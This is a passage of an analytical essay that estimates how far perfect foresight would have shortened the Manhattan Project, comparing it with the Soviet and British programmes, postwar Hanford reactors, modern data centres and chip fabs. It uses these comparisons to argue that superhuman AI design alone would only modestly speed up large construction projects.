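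Lenfle argues that the routes did more than give Groves several options to choose from. In 1944 the project linked the enrichment plants, and Oppenheimer moved most of his laboratory from the gun to implosion. Both changes were possible because the alternatives already existed. The parallel strategy therefore seems more valuable than simple insurance against failure, since even the weaker methods became useful.

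The next table shows what a planner with perfect foresight could have left out, because that planner would not need backups in case a method failed or spare parts in case the plan changed. The enrichment figures are Ord's percentages of the $1.8 billion.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electromagnetic enrichment | About $450 million |
| Gaseous diffusion | About $490 million |
| Other enrichment work | About $140 million |
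| Heavy water plants, as planned in December 1942 | $20 million |
| Jumbo, the steel vessel for the Trinity test | $12 million |
| Total | About $1.1 billion |

That is about 60 per cent of the money. In the central blueprint case, foresight saves 25 per cent of the time. The heavy water was an alternative to graphite for future reactors, and Hanford didn't need it.

The planner could also have spent less at Hanford. On 5 October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25 or 50 per cent, and was horrified to hear that they might be wrong by a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

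The reviewers later settled on a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium a month. A bomb turned out to need 6.2 kilograms, and one Hanford reactor at full power makes about 5.6 kilograms a month, so a single reactor would have come close to the goal of one bomb a month. The other two reactors and their water plants made up a good part of Hanford's $390 million cost, although the Army would certainly have used the extra plutonium.

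Unused research, by contrast, was cheap. The Chicago laboratory's budget for 1943 to 1946 was about $31 million, less than 2 per cent of the project's spending. Smyth thought that any one of the unused investigations might have rescued Hanford if something had gone wrong there. The lack of foresight was expensive mainly because the project built factories for methods that the planner would have left out.

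Some of the savings could have shortened the schedule, but only by freeing workers for Hanford. In January 1944, Hanford had 16,500 fewer workers than its most demanding schedule required. K-25 and Y-12 each employed more than that at their peaks. Without the enrichment plants, there should have been enough welders and pipefitters to build the reactor and T Plant at the same time, if the camp could house them.

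## Programmes that began with the answers

The Soviet Union and Britain started bomb programmes already knowing much of what the Manhattan Project had to find out. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it. Both programmes still took longer than the American one, which seems to count against the estimate that a planner with complete blueprints would have saved eight or nine months.

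| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 23 September 1942 | 20 August 1945 | 8 January 1947 |
| First production reactor starts | 26 September 1944 | 10 June 1948 | October 1950 |
| First plutonium | 2 February 1945 | 16 April 1949 | March 1952 |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 3 October 1952 |
| Months from decision to reactor | 24 | 34 | 45 |
| Months from reactor to plutonium | 4 | 10 | 18 |
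| Months from plutonium to test | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Months in all | 34 | 48 | 69 |

(The American plutonium date is the first delivery to Los Alamos and the other two are for the first metal, which flatters the Americans slightly.)

The last stage took about the same time everywhere. The central blueprint estimate also allows about four months between the first cooled slugs and a finished bomb, so that part of the estimate looks reasonable. The Soviet and British programmes lost time earlier, in getting a reactor to run and then extracting plutonium from its fuel.

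### The Soviet Union

On 28 September 1942, five days after Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, Stalin signed an order to resume uranium research. The effort stayed small for three years. Chernyshev (2025), who works at the Russian weapons laboratory and writes admiringly of the programme, says intelligence was paramount in this period. In 1943, after learning that Fermi's reactor had worked, the programme's scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, decided to concentrate on plutonium.

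On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet government set up a Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, to run all atomic work. The committee's decisions became government orders within about a week, so the programme no longer lacked authority. In 1946 a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of Smyth's official account of the American project.

The Soviet leaders therefore had most of the answers and more power than Groves. Their original plan called for a first test in 1947, but by January of that year they had to push the date back, and they ended up almost two years late. The plan had allowed a little over two years, close to the central blueprint estimate of 767 days, and it was badly wrong even though the Soviet planners had much the same knowledge as the blueprint assumes.

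If they were wrong for lack of something that the United States also lacked in 1942, the estimate is doubtful.

### Uranium

The main cause was a shortage of uranium. Chernyshev reports that Soviet mines yielded only 2 tonnes of uranium in concentrates in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945. He argues that deciding earlier to build the bomb would not have produced it much sooner, because the country lacked the uranium.

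The first Soviet reactor, an experimental one in Moscow called F-1, needed about 35 tonnes of uranium metal. It started 492 days after the decision, on 25 December 1946. Fermi's reactor had started 70 days after Groves took charge. The first Soviet production reactor, reactor A, needed another 120 to 150 tonnes, depending on the source.

Most of this uranium seems to have come from Germany. Soviet teams removed 35 tonnes of metal and 300 tonnes of uranium compounds, from which Chernyshev thinks the factories could extract 150 to 200 tonnes of metal, about as much as the two reactors needed together. Kurchatov told a colleague that one haul of 100 tonnes had brought the reactor forward by several years.

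The mining figures make this plausible. In 1947 the main Soviet mining combine produced enough concentrate for about 25 tonnes of metal, and in 1948 it doubled its output. If output had then stayed level, the combine would have needed until the second half of 1950 to supply both reactors. Without German or other foreign uranium, reactor A would have started at least two years later, however well its designers understood it.

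This problem doesn't carry over to the United States of 1942, which had plenty of ore and a working refinery.

The factories also had to learn to make materials the scientists already knew they needed. The German scientist Nikolaus Riehl helped develop production of pure uranium metal at a plant near Moscow in 1945 and 1946. The F-1 reactor alone needed over 400 tonnes of very pure graphite. American companies had solved or nearly solved both problems by the autumn of 1942.

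### The first Soviet production reactor

Chernyshev writes that 45,000 people built the plutonium plant in the Urals with minimal equipment, in the same time as the Americans had taken at Hanford. The workforce was about the size of Hanford's at its peak, but the dates don't support the claim about time. Reactor A started 922 days after the government ordered the plant on 1 December 1945, whereas B Reactor started 619 days after Groves approved the Hanford site.

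Reactor A also differed from the American B Reactor in having vertical channels instead of horizontal ones and a design power of 100 megawatts instead of 250. Soviet engineers had to draw up the design themselves, so the Soviet programme resembles the answers-only case more than the blueprint case.

Diakov's *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* (2011) reports that reactor A reached full power 12 days after it started. F Reactor had taken 11 days, so the similar time gives the estimate some support.

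But the reactor had two partial meltdowns in its first two months. Its aluminium channel liners corroded, its slugs swelled, and water leaked into the graphite. After each leak the operators shut the reactor down for up to ten hours to dry it out. By January 1949 the leaks were so frequent that the operators stopped the reactor and replaced every liner, which took until 26 March.

Perfect foresight would have prevented much of this. Diakov says engineers later dealt with the corrosion by choosing better aluminium alloys and treating the water. Spies could not have told Kurchatov which alloy would survive in a reactor that nobody had built. But a planner who copied B Reactor would know from the reactor's record that its tubes held up well enough to make the plutonium.

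The three-month shutdown may not have delayed the first bomb by much. Reactor A made about 100 grams of plutonium a day at first, so its slugs would have contained 6.2 kilograms by late August 1948, a year before the test. It had made 16.5 kilograms by the end of 1948, but the difficulty was extracting the plutonium from the slugs.

According to Diakov, slugs spent about 100 days in the reactor and 30 to 40 days cooling. On that timetable they would have been ready for separation in early November, but the separation plant took in its first batch on 22 December, the day it opened. This suggests that the slugs waited six or seven weeks for the plant, although reactor stoppages may account for some of that time. The first metal came almost four months later. The Soviet Union had the same kind of delay that an American planner would face by speeding up the reactor and neglecting T Plant.

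Kate Brown, a historian of the Urals plant, describes managers who cut corners on training, buildings and radiation monitoring. Security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints while keeping them ignorant of how dangerous the materials were. Chernyshev admits that hundreds of people received high doses of radiation. Many of the people operating the plant knew very little of what the leaders knew, which is unlikely to have sped up the work.

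### What the Soviet record says about other parts of the estimate

The B Reactor example assumed that the reactor ran at half power through a warm summer, which added more than seven weeks. Diakov reports that Kurchatov later proposed running reactor A at 170 to 190 megawatts in winter and about a fifth lower, at 140 to 150, in summer, when the cooling water was warmer.

If B Reactor had lost a fifth of its power throughout, T Plant would have needed about 115 days instead of 100 to separate enough plutonium for a bomb. This reduces the delay from seven weeks to two. Reactor A was smaller and used a different water supply, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is more reliable than a guess.

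The bomb itself is harder to judge. The weapons laboratory, KB-11, was set up in April 1946. In 1947 it had 1,285 employees, but only 36 were researchers and 86 were engineers or technicians. Los Alamos had about 2,500 people at its peak. Although KB-11 set out to copy the American implosion bomb, it set off more than 100 tonnes of explosives during development.

The laboratory had 1,238 days between its founding and the test. Most of that time can't have been necessary, because there was no plutonium for a bomb until 1949 and so no reason to hurry. Still, all those explosions suggest that even a laboratory with a finished design has a lot of checking to do, probably more than the 138 days in the central estimate allow. In that estimate, the bomb design could be about six months late without affecting the finishing date, so there is time for more checking.

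Enrichment went slowly. The government ordered a gaseous diffusion plant on 1 December 1945, but the plant did not produce uranium that was 75 per cent uranium-235 until November 1949. The operators mastered the process only in 1950, even though they knew from Oak Ridge that the method worked and had German scientists to help. This supports the slower of the two estimates for an early K-25, which has the enriched uranium ready in March 1945. It also makes the quickest centrifuge dates even harder to accept.

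Overall, the Soviet programme took 703 days longer than the central blueprint estimate. If the estimate is right, the Soviet Union's disadvantages must have delayed it by nearly two years compared with a well-informed American planner. Poor uranium supplies or a shortage of trained people could account for much of that delay. At the end of 1945 the main Soviet institutes had about 340 physicists, of whom about 140 worked on nuclear problems. But the 703-day gap would also fit an estimate that was several months too optimistic, so the Soviet case can't show whether the estimate is right.

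### Britain

British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and on reactor research in Canada during the war. William Penney, who later led the design of the British bomb, had been at Los Alamos. In August 1946 a new American law ended the sharing of atomic information, and the British then had to rely on what they remembered and what they could work out.

On 8 January 1947, a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. They had already approved a production reactor in December 1945, and the programme would be almost seven years long if counted from then. Work at the Windscale site, on the coast of north-west England, began in September 1947, and the first reactor started in October 1950. That took 37 months, nearly three times the 13 months from the first work on B Reactor's water supply to its start-up.

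Britain had little of the urgency that had driven Hanford, and it was short of steel, builders and engineers after the war. It had also given up the American water-cooled design, because it had no site remote enough to accept the risk of a reactor losing its water, and built air-cooled reactors instead. Its engineers chose a different chemical process for separating plutonium, which British chemists had to develop.

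British experience saved little time on the factories because these choices meant it was experience of a plant that Britain had decided not to build. The separation plant opened only in early 1952, more than a year after the reactor, and the first plutonium metal followed in March.

The British case is weak evidence about the United States of 1942, because nearly every condition except knowledge was less favourable in Britain, and much of that knowledge was about a different plant from the one Britain built. It is still a useful warning for the free-choice planner. A planner who departs from the historical design cannot rely on the record of what went wrong with it, unless foresight also covers plants that nobody has built.

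### A German bomb that nobody tried to build

Popp and colleagues, whose 2026 study was cited earlier for its figures on plutonium production, asked whether Germany could have built a few plutonium bombs in time to change the course of the war if everything had gone as well as possible.

Their four-year window opens in June 1940, when German scientists could read in an American journal that uranium in a reactor should turn into a new, long-lived element. It closes around the Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944, after which a few bombs would have come too late.

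Popp and colleagues used the costs, staff numbers and durations of the Manhattan Project to ask whether Germany had the resources for the plutonium part of it. They didn't draw up a detailed schedule for an imaginary project. They used the V-2 rocket programme as the limit on money and labour. That programme cost about 2 billion marks and exploited some 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died.

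Of the four years, about three are for building the bombs, as in the Manhattan Project, and one is for the basic research, which had taken the Allies roughly three. The study assumes that German scientists would have worked no faster than Allied ones and would have met no major delays. It rules out enriched uranium because producing it was far beyond Germany's means.

The verdict is that success within four years was "not totally impossible but very unlikely". The obstacles were mostly physical:

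- Germany produced about 13.7 tonnes of uranium metal during the war, while the Oak Ridge pilot reactor alone held about 100.
- German graphite was too impure for a reactor, so the programme would have needed heavy water. A small American heavy-water reactor used 6.3 tonnes of it, and the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany made at most 180 kilograms a month.
- Germany had no working cyclotron until near the end of the war, and therefore no way to make even tiny samples of plutonium for its chemists.
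- Bombing would have forced the reactors and separation plants into caverns.

At its best rate, the Norwegian plant would have taken 35 months to fill that one small reactor, which ran at 0.3 megawatts. A useful production reactor would have needed hundreds of times as much power. (The uranium figure is hard to reconcile with Chernyshev's 35 tonnes of metal removed from Germany, so one of them is probably wrong.)

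Knowledge could have solved the German graphite problem, for example. German physicists measured their graphite accurately and correctly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. A planner with foresight would have told them that American graphite, made from oil instead of coal, was purer, and that a reactor could be built without heavy water.

The study is a weak check on the American estimate because its durations come from the Manhattan Project, so agreement between the two would prove nothing. Its assumption of no major delays is also hard to reconcile with those durations, since the three American years already include the xenon shutdown, the trouble with slugs and the failure of the plutonium gun. A German project without such troubles should have needed less than three years for that stage, at least before allowing for bombing and shortages. The central blueprint estimate implies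 a little over two years if Germany had also had American industry, which it did not.

### The reactors Hanford built after the war

The closest thing to a real test of the blueprint case took place at Hanford. In December 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army that year, ordered two more reactors there, H and DR. DR stood next to D Reactor and was supposed to replace it. C Reactor followed during the Korean War.

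By then the builders had complete drawings and three working examples to copy. They also had a town, a railway, a power supply and an established site.

| Reactor | Approved | Construction starts | Reactor starts | Months of construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 16 January 1943 (site) | June to October 1943 | September 1944 | 12 to 16 |
| H | December 1947 | By April 1948 | October 1949 | 18 to 22 |
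| DR | December 1947 | By April 1948 | October 1950 | 30 to 34 |
| C | 23 January 1951 | June 1951 | November 1952 | 17 |

The start-up dates for H and DR come from the Hanford Site's *H Reactor* and its page on D Reactor. The range for B Reactor reflects the different starting dates discussed earlier, from ASCE's 7 June to the first stakes in October.

None of the later reactors was built faster than B. Two larger ones, K-West and K-East, took even longer. President Truman authorised them in February 1952, and K-East was the last to start, in the spring of 1955.

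Differences in design explain only part of this. H Reactor was nearly a copy of the wartime design, with purer graphite and smaller blocks around the tubes. C Reactor kept the same basic design but was rated at 750 megawatts, three times the power of B. The K reactors were much bigger and had new pumps and concrete shields.

Urgency explains more. DR and H had the same approval date and essentially the same drawings, but DR started a year after H. According to the Hanford Site account, the commission built DR because scientists feared D Reactor would fail, but they solved D's problems at about the time DR was finished. DR was also meant to share D's water supply, which may have been a problem while D was still running.

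The workforce was smaller too. Hanford had 14,671 construction workers in 1948, about a third of the wartime peak, and some of them were building houses.

Adjusting for working hours gives a crude correction. Wartime crews worked up to 60 hours a week. If the crews at H Reactor worked 40, a 60-hour week would have fitted the same hours per worker into two-thirds of the time, or 12 to 15 months, almost exactly as long as B Reactor took. This probably shortens H Reactor's time too much, because the commission's managers also demanded overtime, but it ignores the smaller workforce, which would justify shortening it further.

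So complete drawings don't seem to have sped up construction itself. This supports leaving B Reactor's construction time unchanged in the estimate, and casts some doubt on the few weeks that foresight might have saved there.

The time before construction is more worrying. C Reactor's builders took more than four months to go from approval to starting work, even though they already had a contractor, land, housing and drawings of the basic design. They presumably spent some of that time adapting the design to higher power. The central estimate gives a planner in 1942 seven months to sign DuPont, acquire the land, build a camp and start on the reactor. This is possible in wartime, but it leaves little room for delays.

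With the slow figures for those early steps, reactor work starts on Day 251 instead of Day 214, and the central blueprint date moves from 29 October to 5 December 1944.

A harsher test uses H Reactor's peacetime pace without correction. H took between 640 and 700 days from approval to start-up, compared with 566 in the central estimate. If B Reactor had started 74 to 134 days later and everything afterwards had gone as planned, the bomb would still have been ready between 11 January and 12 March 1945, four to six months before the Trinity test.

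## What this implies for projects designed by advanced AI

A planner who knew every answer in September 1942 would still have needed about three-quarters of the time the Manhattan Project took. AI systems may one day be far better at design than any human engineer, but if the Manhattan Project is a fair guide, that ability alone would not speed up large construction projects very much.

The argument has five steps:

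1. A planner with perfect foresight knows at least as much as any designer could work out, however intelligent, because foresight includes the results of experiments.
2. With that knowledge and complete blueprints, the central estimate for the first bomb is still 767 days, compared with 1,027 in reality.
3. So no designer, human or artificial, could have cut the schedule by much more than a quarter through better design alone.
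4. Other large projects that depend on new factories resemble the Manhattan Project in the ways that matter.
5. Superhuman design alone would therefore not shorten those projects much either.

The estimated saving of a quarter is uncertain, ranging from 16 to 37 per cent depending on the blueprint estimate used. The estimate also applies only to a planner who copies the historical plants, and a better designer might choose different ones.

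The claim that other projects are similar to the Manhattan Project is also doubtful. If Groves had not gambled on designing Hanford early, the project would have taken about 1,303 days, and perfect foresight would have cut that by 41 per cent. Most project managers are more cautious than Groves was, so an AI designer could probably remove more waiting from their projects.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the effect on a whole job of speeding up only part of it. If a share p of the time goes s times faster, then:

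speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches its upper limit of 1 ÷ (1 − p).

In the central blueprint case, foresight removes 260 of the 1,027 days, so p is about 0.25. The table shows what happens if an AI speeds up that part of the project without eliminating it.

| Speed of the avoidable part | Total days | Speed-up of the whole project |
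|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 897 | 1.14 |
| 10 times faster | 793 | 1.30 |
| 100 times faster | 770 | 1.33 |
| Takes no time | 767 | 1.34 |

An AI that found answers ten times faster would have saved 234 of the 260 days. Making it ten times faster again would have saved only another 23.

Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* applies the same formula to science and engineering. He guesses that AI could address perhaps 90 per cent of what holds back pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 per cent, which would allow a speed-up of about 1.4 times, because people must still build prototypes, test them, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. The figure for the Manhattan Project is close to aviation's. He admits that the shares could change once AI passes some threshold, which could make the speed-up larger.

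### Where the law misleads

Amdahl's law assumes that tasks run one after another, so a day saved on any task shortens the whole project by a day. It can be badly wrong for a project where many tasks run in parallel.

Removing the 226-day search for an implosion design would have shortened the project by three days, because the plutonium would not have arrived any sooner. Amdahl's law gives a speedup factor of 1.28 for the same change.

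The error is larger if we add up the time saved on every job, which comes to 972 days. Dividing that by the project's 1,027 days gives p = 0.95 and a project that finishes almost 19 times faster, when the true figure is 1.34 times.

Faster construction runs into the same problem. The camp and the reactor take up 479 of the 767 days in the central blueprint schedule. If AI helped crews build everything twice as fast, the reactor would be ready on Day 314 but would stand empty until its fuel arrived on Day 478. The bomb would then be complete on Day 692, rather than on Day 528 as Amdahl's law predicts. Even if the planner could also get the fuel in time, the rest of the bomb would not be ready until Day 572.

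The law can also understate the gain, because its formula has no term for jobs that can overlap once the answers are known. For example, engineers with perfect foresight could have drawn up plans for the reactor and the separation plant at the same time, rather than one after the other.

The p of 0.25 used above avoids these errors because it comes from a schedule that already accounts for parallel work, but for the same reason the formula only restates the result. To predict how AI would affect a new project, one has to recalculate the critical path after each change.

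### Would a blueprint still have meant four years?

Some people go further and think blueprints would have saved no time. One claim from online discussions of AI is that a complete blueprint of the bomb, with a parts list and the sources of all the materials, would still have left about four years of work.

An estimate of four years with the blueprint can't be right for the United States in 1942. Four years from Groves's appointment is September 1946, fourteen months after the Trinity test, which would imply that the blueprint slowed the project down. Even counting from 1 January 1942, the real project took only three and a half years to reach the test. The blueprint estimate is about 25 months, or 28 with the slowest assumptions.

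Four years is, as it happens, almost exactly how long the Soviet Union took, but it was short of uranium.

The reasoning behind the claim is stronger than the number. Even with perfect foresight, someone still has to build the factories, and building them took most of the Manhattan Project's time.

### Designing something easier to build

One reply is that a superhuman designer might find a process that needs a smaller plant than Hanford, or one that ordinary workshops could make quickly. The gas centrifuge is the obvious candidate from 1942. In the most optimistic case, it would have brought the bomb forward by 16 months instead of 12.

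Nobody has worked out in detail how quickly factories could have made the machines. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds the same gap in forecasts about advanced AI. It quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a fast-growing population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

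Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. Epoch AI is less sure about the step from very capable AIs to very advanced machines, because people rarely ask how hard a given machine is to build. It suggests choosing a specific technology, specifying what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating the time or resources they would need to build it.

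We know of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that its capacity could double in a matter of weeks. That is much faster than anything in the record of the Manhattan Project, because he designed the system for speed of construction from the outset. But the design assumes that the robots are already available.

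Epoch AI also defends this kind of study against the charge that it never works, citing examples such as Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel. It concedes that it chose successful examples. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but it took another 41 years for a rocket to reach space.

Imagining a 1942 planner with perfect foresight is a similar exercise, with the advantage that we know how the technology turned out. Even so, its plausible dates span seven months, and estimates for nanotechnology will be much less certain.

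### More workers, then robots

The estimate for the Manhattan Project assumes a fixed amount of labour, but advanced AI might change how much is available. This is probably the most important objection to applying the estimate to projects designed by AI, since construction took up so much of the Manhattan Project's schedule.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes how this might happen. It expects AI to begin by directing human workers, perhaps by watching them through phone cameras and advising each one, and thinks this could raise physical output about tenfold.

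The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker, and the best firms produce about three times as much as the average firm. People who lose office jobs to AI could move into manual work, which might double output. Multiplying these together gives a 9- to 12-fold increase in output.

Hanford would have gained less than that. DuPont was presumably well above the average firm, so the project already had much of the factor-of-three gain. The extra workers would have helped more, if the camp could have housed them.

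More labour can also increase output without increasing speed. Ten times as much labour might build ten reactors in the time it takes to build one, but not one reactor in a tenth of the time, because only so many welders fit around a reactor and the graphite can't go in before the base is level.

Next, in Forethought's account, robots replace the human workers and start building more robots. The main text estimates that their number could double in about a year at first, though an appendix gives "a few years". Forethought estimates this doubling time in two ways.

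The first compares American factories with what they produce. They use roughly $2 of buildings and machines for every $1 of value they add in a year, so if all the value added went into new factories, the stock of buildings and machines would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

The second starts from a robot that costs $100,000. Because it works day and night, and twice as well as an average labourer, it does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. But new robots need new factories, which take one to two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Forethought therefore raises its estimate to between one and two years, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of the cost.

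So the time it takes to build a factory limits the first few doublings here too. If the number of robots doubles every year, a tenfold increase takes about three years and four months. A two-year project would end with only four times as many robots as it had at the start.

Later projects would benefit much more. Forethought expects robots to get cheaper as factories make more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. If the number at first doubles every year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first eightfold increase takes three years, the second 18 months and the third nine months. A project that began in the sixth year could then draw on hundreds of times as many robots as there were at the start.

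Forethought and Epoch AI disagree about how far this could go. Forethought notes that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and treats doubling in days or weeks as the upper limit on speed. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but thinks they are weak evidence about what AI could do.

### Progress that needs little building

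An AI that can improve its own algorithms doesn't have to wait for new factories to be built, at least until it needs more computers than are available.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, relies heavily on this. It argues that AI is more likely than not to drive a century of technological progress within a decade. It gives roughly even odds that each software improvement from AI research would lead to a larger one.

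It also imagines the last hundred years running ten times faster, so that the first bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months after the Manhattan Project starts. Groves would have had 105 days at that pace, and on Day 105 of the real project he had not yet approved the Hanford site. The example is meant to show how little time leaders would have to make decisions. It isn't a forecast that anyone could build plutonium factories in three months.

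The same work does account for physical limits. It predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields with slow experiments, such as drug development. It argues that a century of progress would need roughly a thousandfold increase in research effort, and adds another factor of ten to allow for experiments and equipment. Even its conservative scenario has research effort growing about ten-million-fold in a decade, which it concludes is far more than enough.

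The Manhattan Project suggests that dividing a project's expected duration by ten is the wrong way to allow for advanced AI. If some steps take a fixed time, more thinking can't shorten them, so it stops helping once everything else is done. In the figures above, thinking ten times faster already gives almost all the possible benefit.

But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* is about progress as a whole, where rapid advances in one field can make up for slow ones in another. That doesn't work within a single project. The Manhattan Project needed plutonium from B Reactor, for example, and advances in mathematics could not have replaced it.

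The two positions are therefore more compatible than they look. Software could improve enormously while a particular power station or chip factory still took years to build. The positions differ on how soon better software would lead to machines that build faster, which depends on the robots.

### Some answers need a plant first

The planner with perfect foresight also knows the results of experiments in advance, which no AI would. A real AI would start with what people already knew and have to learn the rest by experiment.

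Some of the answers the project lacked in 1942 would have taken little work to find. A cleverer team might have thought of running Zinn's twelve-hour xenon test before B Reactor started. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones.

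Some questions could not be answered without measurements. No designer, however intelligent, could have determined whether plutonium would work in a gun-type bomb before the Oak Ridge pilot reactor had made some to measure.

A very good planner without perfect foresight could still have hedged by having Los Alamos work equally on implosion and the gun from the beginning, for a small fraction of the cost of Hanford. This would have recovered much of the benefit of knowing in advance which design would be needed, though it would have taken people away from other work. Resolving uncertainty with a full test, as at Trinity, took more resources because it used up a whole bomb's worth of plutonium.

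If these experiments meant that an AI could remove only half of the avoidable delay, the bomb would have been ready on Day 897, in March 1945, about four months earlier than it was.

The need for new tools raises a similar difficulty. A centrifuge plant needs precision machine tools, and robot builders need robot factories. Forethought itself expects that producing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfected design. The first robots would come sooner if existing factories switched to making them, as car plants switched to making weapons during the war.

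### Data centres today

AI data centres are a good modern comparison because their builders are in a hurry, have a lot of money and mostly know what to build. Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to track three of the largest in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Colossus 2* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. The table shows the days since land clearing began and the power available to the computers.

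| Site | Land clearing starts | First computers running | Later stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 31 May 2024 | 483 days (103 megawatts) | 884 days (824 megawatts) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 28 February 2025 | 233 days (239 megawatts) | 472 days (946 megawatts) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 9 February 2024 | 500 days (398 megawatts) | 983 days (1,037 megawatts) |

(Most of these dates are estimates, and the last stages at Abilene and New Carlisle are the least certain.)

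The first building at Abilene took 483 days, and B Reactor took 477, counting from the earliest reported start of construction. The match is a coincidence, but eighty years of better machinery and computer-aided design have not made a large, urgent project obviously faster. Abilene took this long even though, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, thousands of people worked on the first buildings 24 hours a day.

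Colossus 2 was about twice as fast. Its owner started next to an existing building and put gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved sooner. This supports the reply about building less. It also shows that historical construction times are not fixed, and that a planner who chose the site and power supply well might have beaten some of the times used for Hanford.

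Even well-informed forecasts of these projects were too optimistic. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach a gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Total power is about 1.3 times the power for the computers alone, so on the later estimates the sites reached a gigawatt in about March, June and November. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved back the date for Abilene's last buildings after a post by Oracle implied that the site had less power running than expected.

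Better design would not have removed many of the remaining obstacles. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed finance, equipment and political opposition as the difficulties facing OpenAI's American sites. The town of Lordstown had banned future data centres.

### Chip factories

Chip factories take longer to build than data centres, and they matter more to the argument about AI because more AI eventually needs more chips. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives typical build times from Exyte, which designs and builds such factories.

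| | Before construction | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 months | 24 months | 38 months |
| Taiwan | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

If AI removed all design and permit work in the United States, the total time would fall from 38 months to 24, making projects about 1.6 times as fast. If crews then built as fast as they do in Taiwan, it would fall to 13 months, which is still less than three times as fast as now.

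Exyte attributes Taiwan's lead to quicker permits, round-the-clock construction and experienced workers, who need less detailed blueprints because they know every step. An AI that could pass that experience on to American crews might save a lot of time. Exyte's explanation is better evidence for Forethought's idea of AI-directed labour than for the value of better design.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was close to the blueprint case when it came to Arizona. It already knew how to build a chip factory, but its first one there took about five years from ground-breaking to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. Labour problems, rising costs and cultural barriers slowed it. TSMC now hopes to build later factories in about two years. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production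 at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reports that the second could start mass production in the second half of 2027.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years in total, including a wait of 12 to 18 months for chipmaking equipment. It also estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of computing adds about a year of delay. Automation might shorten these times, but the paper calls that very speculative.

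A semiconductor engineer who develops AI for chip factories has tried to estimate the effect. The engineer assumes that AI does all digital office work ten times faster than people and that capable humanoid robots are also available. Under these assumptions, capacity for advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14. At those rates, it would double in a little over four years instead of a little over five.

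The reasons are similar to those at Hanford. Chip factories depend on a few suppliers of very complicated machines. Engineers find out why chips fail by making them, and each batch can take months. The engineer thinks robots would add little because the production lines are already automated and people mostly do repairs.

The engineer calls the figure a guess. Two or three years is too short for robots to multiply many times. Over ten years, robots might also build the suppliers' factories, a possibility the estimate doesn't cover.
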